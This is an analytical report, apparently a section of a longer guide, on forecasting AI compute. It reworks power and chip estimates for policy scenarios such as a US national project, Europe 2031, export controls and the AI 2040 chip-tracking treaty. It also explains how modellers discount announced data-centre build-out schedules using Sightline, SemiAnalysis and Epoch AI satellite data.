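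Private spending on compute has since passed the 0.8% of GDP that the government spends in the scenario. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, in a 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, expect the largest US technology companies to spend about $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, or 2% of GDP. If the world's stock reaches 55 million H100e at the end of 2026 and the United States has between half and three quarters of it, the country will have at least 27 million H100e, a year earlier than in the scenario. A government that spent 0.8% of GDP would now be a smaller buyer than the industry. It could still pool the chips, and a modeller who updates the scenario should make pooling the rule that changes.

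Berg and Ho leave several obstacles out of the calculation:

- A war over Taiwan could be the reason for such a project, and would also cut off most of its chips.
- A buyer of this size would push up prices.
- Developers usually work up to a very large run through smaller ones, which takes time that money can't easily shorten. Berg and Ho suggest that this partly explains why GPT-4.5 took longer to train than expected.

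### Reworking the power figure

Berg and Ho conclude that 27 million H100e would need 7.4 GW, and that power would therefore not hold the project back. As the first section suggested, they seem to have multiplied by the 40% utilisation. They don't publish the intermediate steps, so the following is a reconstruction from the inputs in their notes:

27M × 1,275 W × 1.1 ≈ 37.9 GW if every chip were an H100

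37.9 GW ÷ 2.05 ≈ 18.5 GW with more efficient chips

18.5 GW × 0.4 ≈ 7.4 GW

The 2.05 is the value that makes the sum 7.4 GW, but it also fits the stated assumptions, which are that efficiency improves 40% a year and that each chip is on trend for the year it ships. If chips from 2025 are 1.4 times as efficient as an H100, those from 2026 are about 2 times as efficient and those from 2027 about 2.7 times. The average, weighted by the purchases in the first method, is 2.0.

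Without the 0.4, the chips would have to be 5.1 times as efficient as an H100 on average. That would take nearly five years of progress at 40% a year, and it exceeds the efficiency of the 2027 chips. So the published figure almost certainly includes the 0.4, and the site would need about 18.5 GW.

| | At 7.4 GW | At 18.5 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Share of demand that 8.8 GW of planned gas plants could meet | all of it | 48% |
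| Cost of gas plants | $8 billion | about $20 billion |
| Extra power to expand the Abilene site, as a share of Texas's generating capacity | 2 to 3% | 10% |
| Extra power to expand the Homer City site, as a share of Pennsylvania's | 6% | 29% |

Money would still not be a problem, since $20 billion is less than 3% of the three-year budget. Finding a site would be much harder. Berg and Ho cite historical examples of around 10 GW of generation in a small area to support the idea of a single site, but 18.5 GW is nearly twice that. Companies had also already planned the 8.8 GW of gas plants, largely for data centres, so the plants are not new supply. The government could move the project to the front of the queue with the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it prioritise orders, but other data centres would then go without that supply.

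The correction affects the estimate of training compute less. With 8.8 GW, the project could run about 13 million H100e, and the same training run would take 210 days instead of 100. It would finish three or four months later but still be more than a year ahead of the baseline. The government could also spread the run over several sites, but Berg and Ho set this option aside to test the hardest case for power.

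### Europe's share of the world's compute

Some policies change where the chips are without changing how many exist. Europe 2031 compares two paths for European AI compute. In the default path, Europe has slightly more than 5% of the world's total in 2031, or 21 GW out of 373 GW. In the story's epilogue, Europe adopts a much more ambitious compute policy and reaches 15%, or about 56 GW.

The world total is the same in both paths because chip suppliers are already working close to full capacity. Europe's gain of just under 10 percentage points therefore comes from other regions. The US share falls by about 9 points from a little under 70%, China's by about 1.5 points from 15%, and the rest of the world's slightly. These losses add up to more than Europe's gain, so the rounding must hide a discrepancy of a few gigawatts.

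Europe 2031 chooses a 15% share of compute as a goal that would put the continent on course to match its share of world GDP, about 25%. It doesn't derive the figure from a subsidy or a planning reform, so the difference of 35 GW isn't an estimate of what a European policy would achieve. The epilogue implies that to meet the goal, European capacity would have to grow from 2 GW at the end of 2026 to 56 GW in 2031, or about 1.95x a year, compared with 1.6x in the default path. Most of the additional sites would open in 2030 and 2031 because large data centres take years to build.

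The target is fixed at 56 GW, so an error in the default path would change how much capacity Europe must add to reach it. The default assumes that companies build most of the European data centres they have announced. If they built only half, Europe would have about 10 GW without the policy and would need another 46 GW instead of 35.

Europe 2031 measures compute in gigawatts, although a gigawatt of Chinese chips does less computing than a gigawatt of American ones. China has about 11.5% of the world's AI compute in gigawatts but only around 5% in H100e. This error cancels out in comparisons between the United States and Europe, which use the same hardware, but not in comparisons between Europe and China. In the default path for 2031, Europe has little more than a third of China's gigawatts, but it would have nearly as much computing power as China if the present efficiency gap lasted.

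### Export controls

Export controls also change who owns the chips. In Europe 2031's epilogue, some American chips that would have gone to China go to Europe instead, which lowers China's share by 1.5 percentage points. That is about 5.6 GW, or a tenth of China's capacity in the default path.

China's loss would be larger when measured in computing power. The two current shares imply that a gigawatt of AI capacity in China provides about 40% as much computing as a gigawatt elsewhere. China's 56 GW in 2031 would then provide as much computing as about 22 GW of American hardware, and losing 5.6 GW of American chips would reduce its computing power by a quarter. This assumes that the efficiency gap lasts until 2031 and that China would otherwise have received full-performance chips. Nvidia has often sold China weaker versions, such as the H800.

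The same method can model a change in the opposite direction. Suppose, as an illustration, that the United States had let China buy an extra tenth of the 35 million H100e that suppliers may sell in 2026.

| H100e at the end of 2026 | Baseline | With extra sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| China | 2.75M | 6.25M |
| Rest of the world | 52.25M | 48.75M |
| Rest of the world's lead | 19x | 8x |

In the baseline, China has 5% of a world stock of 55 million. The extra sales more than double China's stock, while the rest of the world's stock falls by only 7%. A US policymaker who looked only at the American total would therefore miss most of the effect.

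The table assumes that suppliers can't make more chips to meet the extra demand. This is reasonable while packaging and memory limit production, but if suppliers could expand, the rest of the world might lose nothing. The table also leaves out smuggling and the chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Over a longer period, how Chinese chipmakers respond would matter more. Strict controls give them a guaranteed market at home, so a baseline with controls should have more Chinese chip production than a path without them.

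In a policy paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic credits export controls with helping to sustain democracies' large lead in compute. The company competes with Chinese developers and has an interest in the controls. It also says that Chinese models are not far behind in intelligence, which suggests that a large lead in compute produces a much smaller lead in capability.

### A treaty with tradable limits

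*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, describes a scenario in which governments slow AI down. It presents this main scenario, called Plan A, as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under Plan A, the United States and China delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until 2040. In the report's scenario without government action, companies build it in 2030.

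Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, explains how the agreement works:

1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. They can do this because only a few companies design or manufacture them.
2. Inspectors trace the existing chips through sales records and the electricity use of large data centres. The AI Futures Project estimates that they would find 98.5%.
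3. All of these chips move to licensed data centres, where auditors from the other country can check what they are doing.
4. Both countries raise a ceiling on AI capabilities at the same pace, then stop in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts.

Compute keeps growing under the agreement. Plan A favours progress through more chips over better algorithms, because inspectors can guard chips, while an algorithm can leak to a secret project. The participating countries cap production of compute and robots at 4x a year and issue tradable permits. Companies bid up the price of permits until demand falls to the cap. In 2032, the US limits are 5 billion H100e and 80 million robots, and a robot permit costs around $200,000.

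Such a cap slows growth only if sales would otherwise grow faster than it allows. Sales of AI computing power have been growing about 2.5x a year, so a 4x cap would have no effect today. It limits growth in AI 2040 because AI and robots speed up industrial production in the early 2030s. As a result, this slowdown scenario has far more compute than other groups expect without any restriction. If the energy efficiency of chips kept improving by 40% a year from the 550 watts per H100e that AI 2027 gives for 2027, 5 billion H100e would draw about 500 GW in the United States alone. Europe 2031 gives 373 GW for the whole world in 2031.

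The exact limit is also uncertain. Rodriguez and Cox describe a cap of one doubling a year in their summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project. The scenario has about 200 million H100e worldwide at the start of 2029. Doubling every year from there would give 3.2 billion at the end of 2032. That is less than the US limit alone, so the two versions are incompatible, at least for those years.

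Rodriguez and Cox also mention a simpler rule that governments could adopt sooner. Companies would have to use 80% of their compute to serve customers, leaving 20% for research. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training in 2025, so the rule would cut that share by a factor of 2.5. With total compute growing 2.5x a year, this would set the company's research compute back by one year, after which it would grow as fast as before.

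### Chips outside the agreement

The remaining 1.5% of chips could undermine the deal. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project using these chips would need more than a decade to build a dangerous lead. This is one reason Plan A is meant to finish by around 2040.

A small percentage of the future stock can be a lot of compute. In one version, a secret project has about 500,000 H100e in 2029, which is 0.25% of the world total and close to what xAI was using at the end of 2025. If a country hid 1.5% of the world's chips, it would have 3 million H100e, nearly twice OpenAI's estimated total at the end of 2025. The project would be slow compared with the legal industry, but it could repeat anything the leading companies of 2025 had done, and with better algorithms.

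The limits also exclude ordinary computers and phones. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that hundreds of small chips joined together are a poor substitute for an H100, which costs about $40,000, because slow connections and limited memory waste much of their performance. This argument weakens as chips and algorithms improve. Tracking large data centres no longer covers the risk once a dangerous model can be trained or run on a university department's equipment.

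Growth in legal compute also creates a danger, because if the agreement collapsed in 2035, both countries would have many times more chips for a race than before they signed. Plan A therefore puts new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, where neither owner could easily defend them. If the agreement breaks down, each country destroys its own sites before the other can seize them.

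### Would governments agree?

Most criticism of Plan A is about politics. Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists ten common objections, starting with the claims that America would never do it and that China wouldn't either.

The scenario assumes that America makes only good decisions, so America's consent is part of that assumption. Other countries are meant to act in their own interests, which makes China's consent a result that critics can dispute.

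*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's reply to a critic, argues that China is losing the race and that its leaders will recognise how terrible their situation is as AI improves and the United States stays ahead. On this argument, an enforced tie would then be better for them than defeat.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman replies that a shared fear of AI doesn't give the United States and China a deal they can both accept. China would be attracted by access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the terms Washington is least likely to offer. If the United States kept its lead, Beijing would see the treaty as a way of holding China back. Chinese leaders might also fully understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to inspections of military-linked sites.

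This objection is hard to answer within the scenario. The AI Futures Project explains what China would gain, but Friedman's point is about the United States, whose consent the project took for granted. A president who feared losing control of AI might accept a tie with China. But Congress, the courts and the companies that own the data centres would also have a say, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent.

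Friedman also has practical doubts. Plan A needs declarations covering about 99% of the world's AI compute within roughly three years, although by its own assessment many of the necessary monitoring systems don't exist yet. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would want something in return for their cooperation. And data centres that either side could quickly destroy might tempt a government to strike first in a crisis. He would start with narrower steps, such as crisis hotlines, limited inspections and concessions that either side can withdraw.

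Séb Krier, a critic of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, worries more about what would happen if the plan worked. He argues that monitoring data centres and shutting down most training compute would give governments powerful tools for repression. The project responds that US presidents can already take control of a company's production or block its exports, and that Plan A would let the public and other countries see what only the US government can see now. This is a fair point about the United States, but it is less convincing for China, where publishing the rules and the code would not give citizens a way to challenge the state.

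Even if both governments agreed, whether the agreement delayed superintelligence by ten years would depend on when companies would otherwise have built it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Kokotajlo argued that superintelligence is probably only a few years away. If companies would not have built it before 2045, the agreement would restrict them for years without delaying it. The calculation also assumes that the deal lasts, but the project itself estimates roughly even odds of a collapse or serious damage within ten years.

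### From slower compute to slower AI

These differences in compute do not directly show how much more or less capable AI would be. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, provide a way to convert them into differences in capability. They use the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

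In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute and on the quality of algorithms. Better algorithms in turn come from experiments, which also need compute. If training and experiments keep the same shares of the total, the growth rates are proportional:

Future horizon growth = past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth × future compute growth

When the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the time horizon also halves. These are logarithmic rates, so the time horizon doubles every fourteen months instead of every seven.

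The main scenario takes its compute growth from OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The baseline assumes that the past rate continues. AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2029 in the baseline and in 2033 in the main scenario. At 80% reliability, the slowdown delays this milestone by seven years.

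Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If the doubling time rises from seven months to fourteen in 2028, a milestone still two doublings away arrives 14 months late, and one six doublings away arrives 42 months late. Whitfill and colleagues' paths start from slightly different levels of compute, since the baseline begins on the trend line and the slowdown path at the last data point. This difference doesn't affect their forecast, which uses only growth rates.

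An error in the growth rate of the time horizon doesn't cancel in the same way. If the horizon doubles every seven months, the baseline reaches one month about three and a half years after the data ends. If it doubled every four months, the baseline would take two years and reach the milestone in late 2027, before compute growth slows, so the delay would be zero instead of four years. METR has since measured faster growth than the seven-month trend, so the published delays are probably too long for the nearer milestones.

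The evidence for the link between compute and time horizon is limited. Whitfill and colleagues tested it on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in training compute. A single slope for both families explains about 95% of the variation after an adjustment for how efficiently each model used its compute. But the gains seem to level off slightly for the largest models. When the forecast includes this levelling off, the delay in reaching a one-week time horizon rises from two years to seven.

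The model also leaves out the possibility that AI systems become good enough at research to speed up progress without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues call this a software-only singularity and state that their results hold only until it begins. This makes the model a poor tool for checking AI 2040's ten-year delay, because that scenario's baseline includes an intelligence explosion in which AI takes over the research. Growth in the number of human researchers makes less difference, since halving compute growth would still reduce horizon growth by about 45%, instead of 50%, if OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6x a year.

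The other scenarios can be modelled using an estimate by Whitfill and colleagues that the time horizon rises with training compute to the power of 0.454 if algorithms stay the same. With ten times less compute, a developer would have a time horizon 2.8 times shorter, which puts it about ten months behind if time horizons double every seven months. This could help explain how Chinese developers stay close to American ones. Pooling US chips in a national project would give the largest developer about 4.5 times as much compute and double its time horizon, putting it about seven months ahead. It would make further gains later if it also used the chips for experiments.

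Better algorithms also weaken any treaty with a fixed limit on training compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes such limits, again led by the United States and China and enforced by keeping track of chips. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress makes a given amount of compute about 3.5 times as effective each year, although their 95% interval runs from 1.9 to 37. At 3.5x, the largest legal training run would be 43 times as effective after three years. The agreement therefore also bans dangerous research, but a government can hide a few researchers much more easily than a large data centre.

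## Announced build-out schedules and how modellers discount them

Companies often announce schedules for new AI capacity before they have building permits. Modellers use these schedules to estimate capacity over the next two or three years, but first they have to judge how much of the announced capacity will open, and how late.

### What an announcement contains

An announcement usually gives a site's maximum size, a date for the first phase and the name of a partner. The first phase can be much smaller than the maximum. In February 2025, the developer Cloudburst announced a 1.2 GW campus in Texas, of which 50 MW would open in 2026. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros point out in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (2026) that some public estimates still counted all 1.2 GW for 2026. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its own data-centre forecasts.

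Announcements often don't say where the electricity will come from. Latitude Media (2026) reports that a quarter of the 140 large projects due to open worldwide in 2026 had not disclosed a power plan. Some developers also announce projects before they have a customer. In June 2025, APR Energy announced a 400 MW campus in Texas, with the first phase due in early 2026, while it was still looking for partners to develop and use it.

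| | Announced schedule | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The developer, or the company that will use the site | A researcher, agency or consultancy |
| Incentive | To attract investors, customers and local support | To show what follows from an assumption, sometimes in support of a policy |
| Unit | Planned maximum gigawatts, often without saying whether this is IT or facility power | Chips, H100e, gigawatts or terawatt-hours |
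| Meaning of the date | First power, handover of a building, or full capacity | When the result would occur if the conditions held |
| Test of failure | The site opens late, opens smaller or never opens | The conditions hold and the result doesn't follow |

The meaning of an announced date causes the most confusion. Epoch AI notes that some companies call a site operational when it starts to draw power, and others when the first computing cluster is running. In June 2026, Microsoft called its Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin "fully operational ahead of schedule", according to w.media's *Microsoft’s US$ 3.3 billion Wisconsin data center goes live ahead of schedule* (2026). Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* lists one working building of a planned eleven, with 369 MW of an eventual 2,263 MW of IT power. Microsoft was probably describing the first building, but a reader could easily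 count the whole campus's capacity in the 2026 total.

### Stargate's 10 gigawatts

Stargate is a plan by OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the investment company SoftBank to build data centres for OpenAI. Data Center Frontier's *Scaling Stargate* gives the plan's goal as 10 GW for $500 billion.

In September 2025, the Stargate partners announced five new sites. OpenAI wrote that three of them, together with an extension of the main site in Abilene, Texas, "can deliver over 5.5 gigawatts", and that the other two "can scale to 1.5 gigawatts over the next 18 months". Neither statement commits them to building that much. The total is also unclear. Axios' *OpenAI announces five new sites for Stargate data center project* (2025) puts the five new sites at 7 GW, whereas Data Center Frontier includes Abilene and other existing projects in a total of nearly 7 GW. A modeller who picks the wrong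 reading will count Abilene's 1.2 GW twice or leave it out.

Seven months later, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) found activity at all seven US sites, but only Abilene was running.

| Site | Planned facility power | Running in April 2026 | Projected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | 0.3 GW | late 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | 0 | late 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | 0 | late 2028 |
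| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | 0 | late 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | 0 | late 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | 0 | late 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | under 0.3 GW | 0 | unknown |

The seven sites add up to a little over 9 GW of facility power, close to the goal. The developer of the Shackelford site reports 1.4 GW of IT power, which Epoch AI converts to 2 GW of facility power. At the same ratio, the seven sites would have about 6.5 GW of IT power.

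The partners have also changed the plan several times:

- OpenAI gave up the Abilene extension, which would have brought the site to 2.1 GW.
- They halted planned data centres in the UK and Norway, according to MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* (2026).
- Oracle moved several of OpenAI's delivery dates from 2027 to 2028.
- The Milam and Lordstown sites could have reached 1.5 GW by about March 2027 on OpenAI's original wording. Epoch AI now expects Milam to be complete in late 2028 and gives no date for Lordstown.

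Sources give different dates for the New Mexico site. In June 2026, Oracle told investors it would deliver the site to its customer in the first half of 2027. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives 2028 as its completion date. Knuhtsen and colleagues don't expect any power there before 2029, because the site depends on an unapproved gas pipeline. New Mexico's land office refused a route across state land, and federal regulators then opened a full review. Oracle had already replaced its planned gas turbines with cleaner fuel cells to get an air permit, but the fuel cells also need gas from the pipeline. If the whole site slips past 2028, Stargate's total for that year falls from about 9.3 GW to 7.1 GW.

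A cancellation can reduce one company's planned capacity without reducing the country's. After OpenAI dropped the Abilene extension, for example, Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW site. A modeller of OpenAI's compute should subtract that capacity, while a modeller of US electricity demand should keep it and perhaps change its scheduled date.

### How much of 2026's capacity is on time

Sightline Climate, a research firm, counted 140 large data centres worldwide due to open in 2026, with a combined 16 GW. Hiar reported in *Data center construction delays grow* (2026) that the firm expected 30 to 50% of them to slip to 2027 or later. Bloomberg used Sightline's data to arrive at about 12 GW for the United States alone.

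Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that builders had started on about 5 GW of the 16 GW scheduled for 2026, while up to 11 GW showed no sign of construction in February. Such data centres typically take 12 to 18 months to build. If none of the 11 GW opened in 2026, 69% of the year's capacity would be late, well above Sightline's estimate of 30 to 50%. But Sightline's estimate is a share of projects, and a few very large late projects can account for much of the capacity. Sightline may also have expected some developers to build unusually fast.

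In 2025, 26% of 110 projects were late, and nearly 6 GW of capacity opened. If half of the 16 GW scheduled for 2026 is delayed, 8 GW would still open, about a third more than in 2025. Delays are therefore compatible with record growth, which Sightline expected for 2026. Outright cancellations were rare, as Sightline had counted only nine and was tracking 777 projects announced since January 2024. The number of cancellations may rise, because a delay is often the clearest public sign that a project will not go ahead, according to Olivia Wang, a co-author of the Sightline study.

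SynMax, which analyses satellite images, reached a similar conclusion by comparing visible progress, such as cleared land and foundations, with permits and company statements. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026), which draws on a Financial Times report, says about 40% of sites were at risk of delay and that major projects would miss their dates by more than three months.

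One of SynMax's examples is the Stargate site in Shackelford County. Tom's Hardware reports that the entire 1.4 GW campus is due in the second half of 2026, but images from April showed building work on only one of six cleared plots. According to Epoch AI, however, the developer promised only the first building for late 2026. OpenAI and Oracle both said the work was on schedule, which could be true of that building. SynMax thought 2027 was more realistic even for one building. The site may well be late, then, but by months rather than the years suggested by comparing progress with the full 1.4 GW.

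The data company GlobalData, whose analysts wrote the MEED article, sorts projects by stage and by likelihood. Of 583 projects that companies announced in 2025, 526 (90%) had not reached construction by June 2026. GlobalData rated 31 of those 526 as highly likely to go ahead, 387 as moderately likely and 108 as unlikely. An AI data centre takes two to three years or more to permit, power and build, so most projects from 2025 would not be expected to have opened by then, and the 90% share doesn't measure delay. The 149 projects from 2023 that still hadn't begun construction are a stronger sign of delay, although the article doesn't give the total number of projects announced that year.

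### SemiAnalysis's objection

In June 2026, Knuhtsen and colleagues replied to the claim that half of US capacity for 2026 was late or cancelled. They argue that Sightline's list leans towards large, publicly announced projects from inexperienced developers, which are the most likely to fall behind schedule, and that it misses much of what the big cloud companies build without publicity. They say two of those companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction for themselves, more than Sightline found for the entire country.

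They also argue that most of the "delayed" projects were never realistic for 2026. It can take more than four years to go from buying land to finishing a data centre, so they had forecast such projects for 2028 or later from the start. During six months of headlines about delays, their forecast for the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for sites that cloud companies build for themselves and by less than 5% for rented ones.

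The criticism of Sightline's list is persuasive, because the share of projects running late means little unless readers know which projects are on the list. The steady forecast is weaker evidence, because a forecast can stay the same and be wrong. Knuhtsen and colleagues also cite their prediction that the cloud company CoreWeave will have 1.7 GW by the end of 2026, but so far that only matches what CoreWeave told investors. Their underlying data is available only to paying customers, who need Sightline's data as well to compare the two. Counts of what opened during 2026 will test both sides' claims if the counts use the same list of projects.

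Their own cases also show that well-funded projects run late. The developer of a New Jersey site for the cloud company Nebius promised 50 MW by September 2025 and 100 MW by the end of the year. About 25 MW was running in mid-December, and the first 50 MW was complete in January or February. That phase was only four or five months late, but at the end of the year the site had about a quarter of the promised capacity. Knuhtsen and colleagues still consider the construction very fast by industry standards.

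Both sides agree that local opposition stops projects, but disagree about how much capacity it threatens. Wang calls community resistance a real cause of attrition. By April 2026, legislators in at least 12 US states had introduced bills for a moratorium on new data centres. Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that these bills mostly cover places with little planned capacity. Maine's governor vetoed a bill for a statewide ban, but developers had planned less than 5 MW there, so the number of moratoriums is a poor measure of the capacity at risk.

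### From announced to expected capacity

To turn announcements into an estimate, a modeller takes four steps:

1. Count each project once.
2. Sort the projects by stage.
3. Give each stage a weight, the share expected to open on time.
4. Move the late capacity into later years.

**Counting each project once.** Developers often pursue several sites at once to see which gets power and permits first. If a company wants one 1 GW data centre and applies for a grid connection in four places, its requests add 4 GW to the queues. Texas is the most extreme example. ERCOT, which operates most of the state's grid, was assessing over 410 GW of requests from large users in April 2026, nearly five times the state's record demand of about 85 GW. Data centres accounted for over 87% of this, or about 357 GW. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider 311 GW of the data centre requests "phantom" demand, which leaves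 around 46 GW, still more than half of the state's record. They don't fully disclose their method.

By one count, requests for power across the United States rose from over half a terawatt in December 2025 to over a terawatt in June 2026. The chips that suppliers may sell worldwide in 2026 would need almost 25 GW. At that rate, it would take about 40 years of chip sales to use a terawatt.

Texas's Senate Bill 6 requires applicants to show control of a site, pay at least $100,000 for a study and accept cuts to their supply when the grid is short of power. Speculative applications then slowed. The site requirement is probably a stronger filter than the fee, which can't deter many serious developers when a 1 GW AI data centre costs about $30 billion. When a state pauses grid approvals, as Texas has, a modeller can delay projects that still need approval by the length of the pause. Some developers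 may build their own power plants or move to another state rather than wait.

Removing duplicates can make a forecast too low if the modeller then applies a success rate measured on raw applications, which include duplicates. In the example with four applications, one in four gets built, so the historical success rate is 25%. A modeller who removes the duplicates and then applies the 25% expects only 0.25 GW from a company that will build 1 GW.

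Knuhtsen and colleagues sort projects by stage, checking for secured land, a defined source of power and approved permits. A project usually leaves the riskiest stage once it has at least two of these, and preferably all three. Orders for equipment with long delivery times are another good sign, because they require deposits. Money and visible work are poor substitutes for these criteria. The New Mexico site had rich backers and a construction crew, but no approved route for its gas.

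**Weighting.** Take Sightline's figures and suppose, purely for illustration, that 90% of the capacity under construction opens on time and 20% of the rest:

5 GW × 0.9 + 11 GW × 0.2 = 6.7 GW

The 20% is the weak point, because there is little evidence for it.

| Capacity under construction | Weight | Capacity not started | Weight | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 GW | 0.9 | 11 GW | 0.1 | 5.6 GW |
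| 5 GW | 0.9 | 11 GW | 0.2 | 6.7 GW |
| 5 GW | 0.9 | 11 GW | 0.4 | 8.9 GW |
| 10 GW | 0.9 | 11 GW | 0.2 | 11.2 GW |

With the lowest weight, less capacity would open in 2026 than the nearly 6 GW that opened in 2025. Sightline's expectation of a record year therefore implies a weight of about 0.14 or more, if the other inputs are right. The last row assumes that SemiAnalysis is right about the missing construction and doubles the 5 GW. That doubling changes the result more than any weight in the table, so a modeller should check the list of projects before refining the percentages.

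A usable weight for an announced project would come from past projects that were at the same stage the same number of months before their announced date. Sightline's record for 2025 isn't specific enough to provide one. It shows that 74% of projects opened on time, and applying that rate to all 16 GW would give nearly 12 GW. However, the rate covers projects at every stage, and large projects may be late more often than small ones.

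The weighted total also does not show how far the result could be from 6.7 GW. If the 11 GW consists of eleven independent 1 GW sites, each with a 20% chance of opening, the standard deviation is about 1.3 GW. If the sites are all exposed to the same problem, such as a shortage of transformers, they will tend to open or be delayed together. In the extreme case, there is a 20% chance that all 11 GW opens and an 80% chance that none does, and the standard deviation rises to 4.4 GW.

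A project that misses 2026 usually opens later, so leaving it out would make the estimates for 2027 and 2028 too low. Suppose the last 10% of the capacity under construction opens a year late. Suppose also that, of the capacity not yet started, 20% opens on time, 50% opens a year late, 20% opens two years late and 10% never opens.

| | Under construction | Not started | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens in 2026 | 4.5 GW | 2.2 GW | 6.7 GW |
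| Opens in 2027 | 0.5 GW | 5.5 GW | 6.0 GW |
| Opens in 2028 | 0 | 2.2 GW | 2.2 GW |
| Never opens | 0 | 1.1 GW | 1.1 GW |

In this example, 58% of the announced capacity misses its scheduled year, but developers eventually build 93% of it. The estimate for 2026 should also include the projects delayed from 2025.

Short delays matter more when capacity is growing fast. If capacity doubles every year and every site is three months late, the total on any given date is 16% lower than announced. With a full year's delay, it is 50% lower. If the 40% of sites that SynMax expects to be late held 40% of the capacity and were exactly three months late, the total would be only about 6% lower. SynMax expects longer delays, so the shortfall would be larger.

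Cancellations may not reduce the total if the supply of equipment is what limits construction. Some large manufacturers of electrical equipment have orders for the next three to four years, and when one buyer drops out, the next in line takes the slot. A modeller who subtracts the cancelled project should then bring another one forward.

### Tracking sites by satellite

Epoch AI avoids much of this weighting by including a planned site only once construction has begun and the site has a significant chance of completion. In effect, it gives all other planned sites a weight of zero. This suits estimates for the next two or three years, but the database will leave out sites that open in 2029 and are not yet under construction.

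To find out how large a site is, Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment gives an estimate of their power:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lighting. At a Google data centre in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling. The water flow given in a permit converts to almost exactly the same figure. Permits for backup generators provide another check, although some of the largest sites now have much less backup power than they need at their peak.

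Estimating a site's power from its cooling equipment fails when the equipment is hard to identify. Epoch AI first mistook the condensers at Microsoft's Wisconsin site for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site listed at 1,000 MW probably has between about 700 and 1,400 MW.

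At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI's database covered 99 sites with a combined facility power of 20.4 GW. Epoch AI estimates that these sites contain 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%. If the missing sites use the same power per unit of computing, the world total is about 44 GW, with a range of 26 to 68 GW. The chip method gives a similar answer, though agreement was likely with such a wide range. If suppliers have sold 55 million H100e by the end of 2026, AI 2027's average of about 745 watts each gives a total of 41 GW.

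Opening dates are less certain than sizes, because satellite images don't show whether chips are running. Epoch AI normally assumes that a building opens 150 days after its roof is complete, or later if cooling or power is still missing. It corrects the date when a company gives more specific information. In April 2026, Epoch AI had listed four buildings at Abilene as running until an Oracle post implied that only two were, and it then cut its estimate from 0.6 to 0.3 GW.

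Some entries that look like observations are estimates. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, an automatic log, lists an increase at Abilene from 618 to 824 MW on 1 November 2026 under "buildout progress". But Epoch AI estimated this date from how long an earlier building took, according to its *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Oracle had confirmed only the 618 MW, in September, and gave no date for the last two buildings.

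### How Epoch AI's dates have held up

Even schedules based on satellite images have turned out too early. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast when five US sites would pass 1 GW of facility power. The table compares those dates with later records. Those records give IT power, so the table converts them to facility power using Epoch AI's usual ratios or, for Abilene, its estimate of 147 MW per building.

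| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Later record | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | January 2026 | 1.1 GW from late March | about 2 months |
| Colossus 2 (xAI) | February 2026 | 1.3 GW from mid-June | about 4 months |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | March 2026, borderline | 0.8 GW from mid-June | not reached |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | 0.8 GW in late November | not reached |
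| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | 0.9 GW in September, 1.2 GW from November (estimate) | about 4 months |

The date for New Carlisle has some independent support. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* bases it on how long earlier buildings at the site took. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* also found from satellite images that the site passed 1 GW in March. For Colossus 2, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* combines cooling and power estimates with figures from a company filing.

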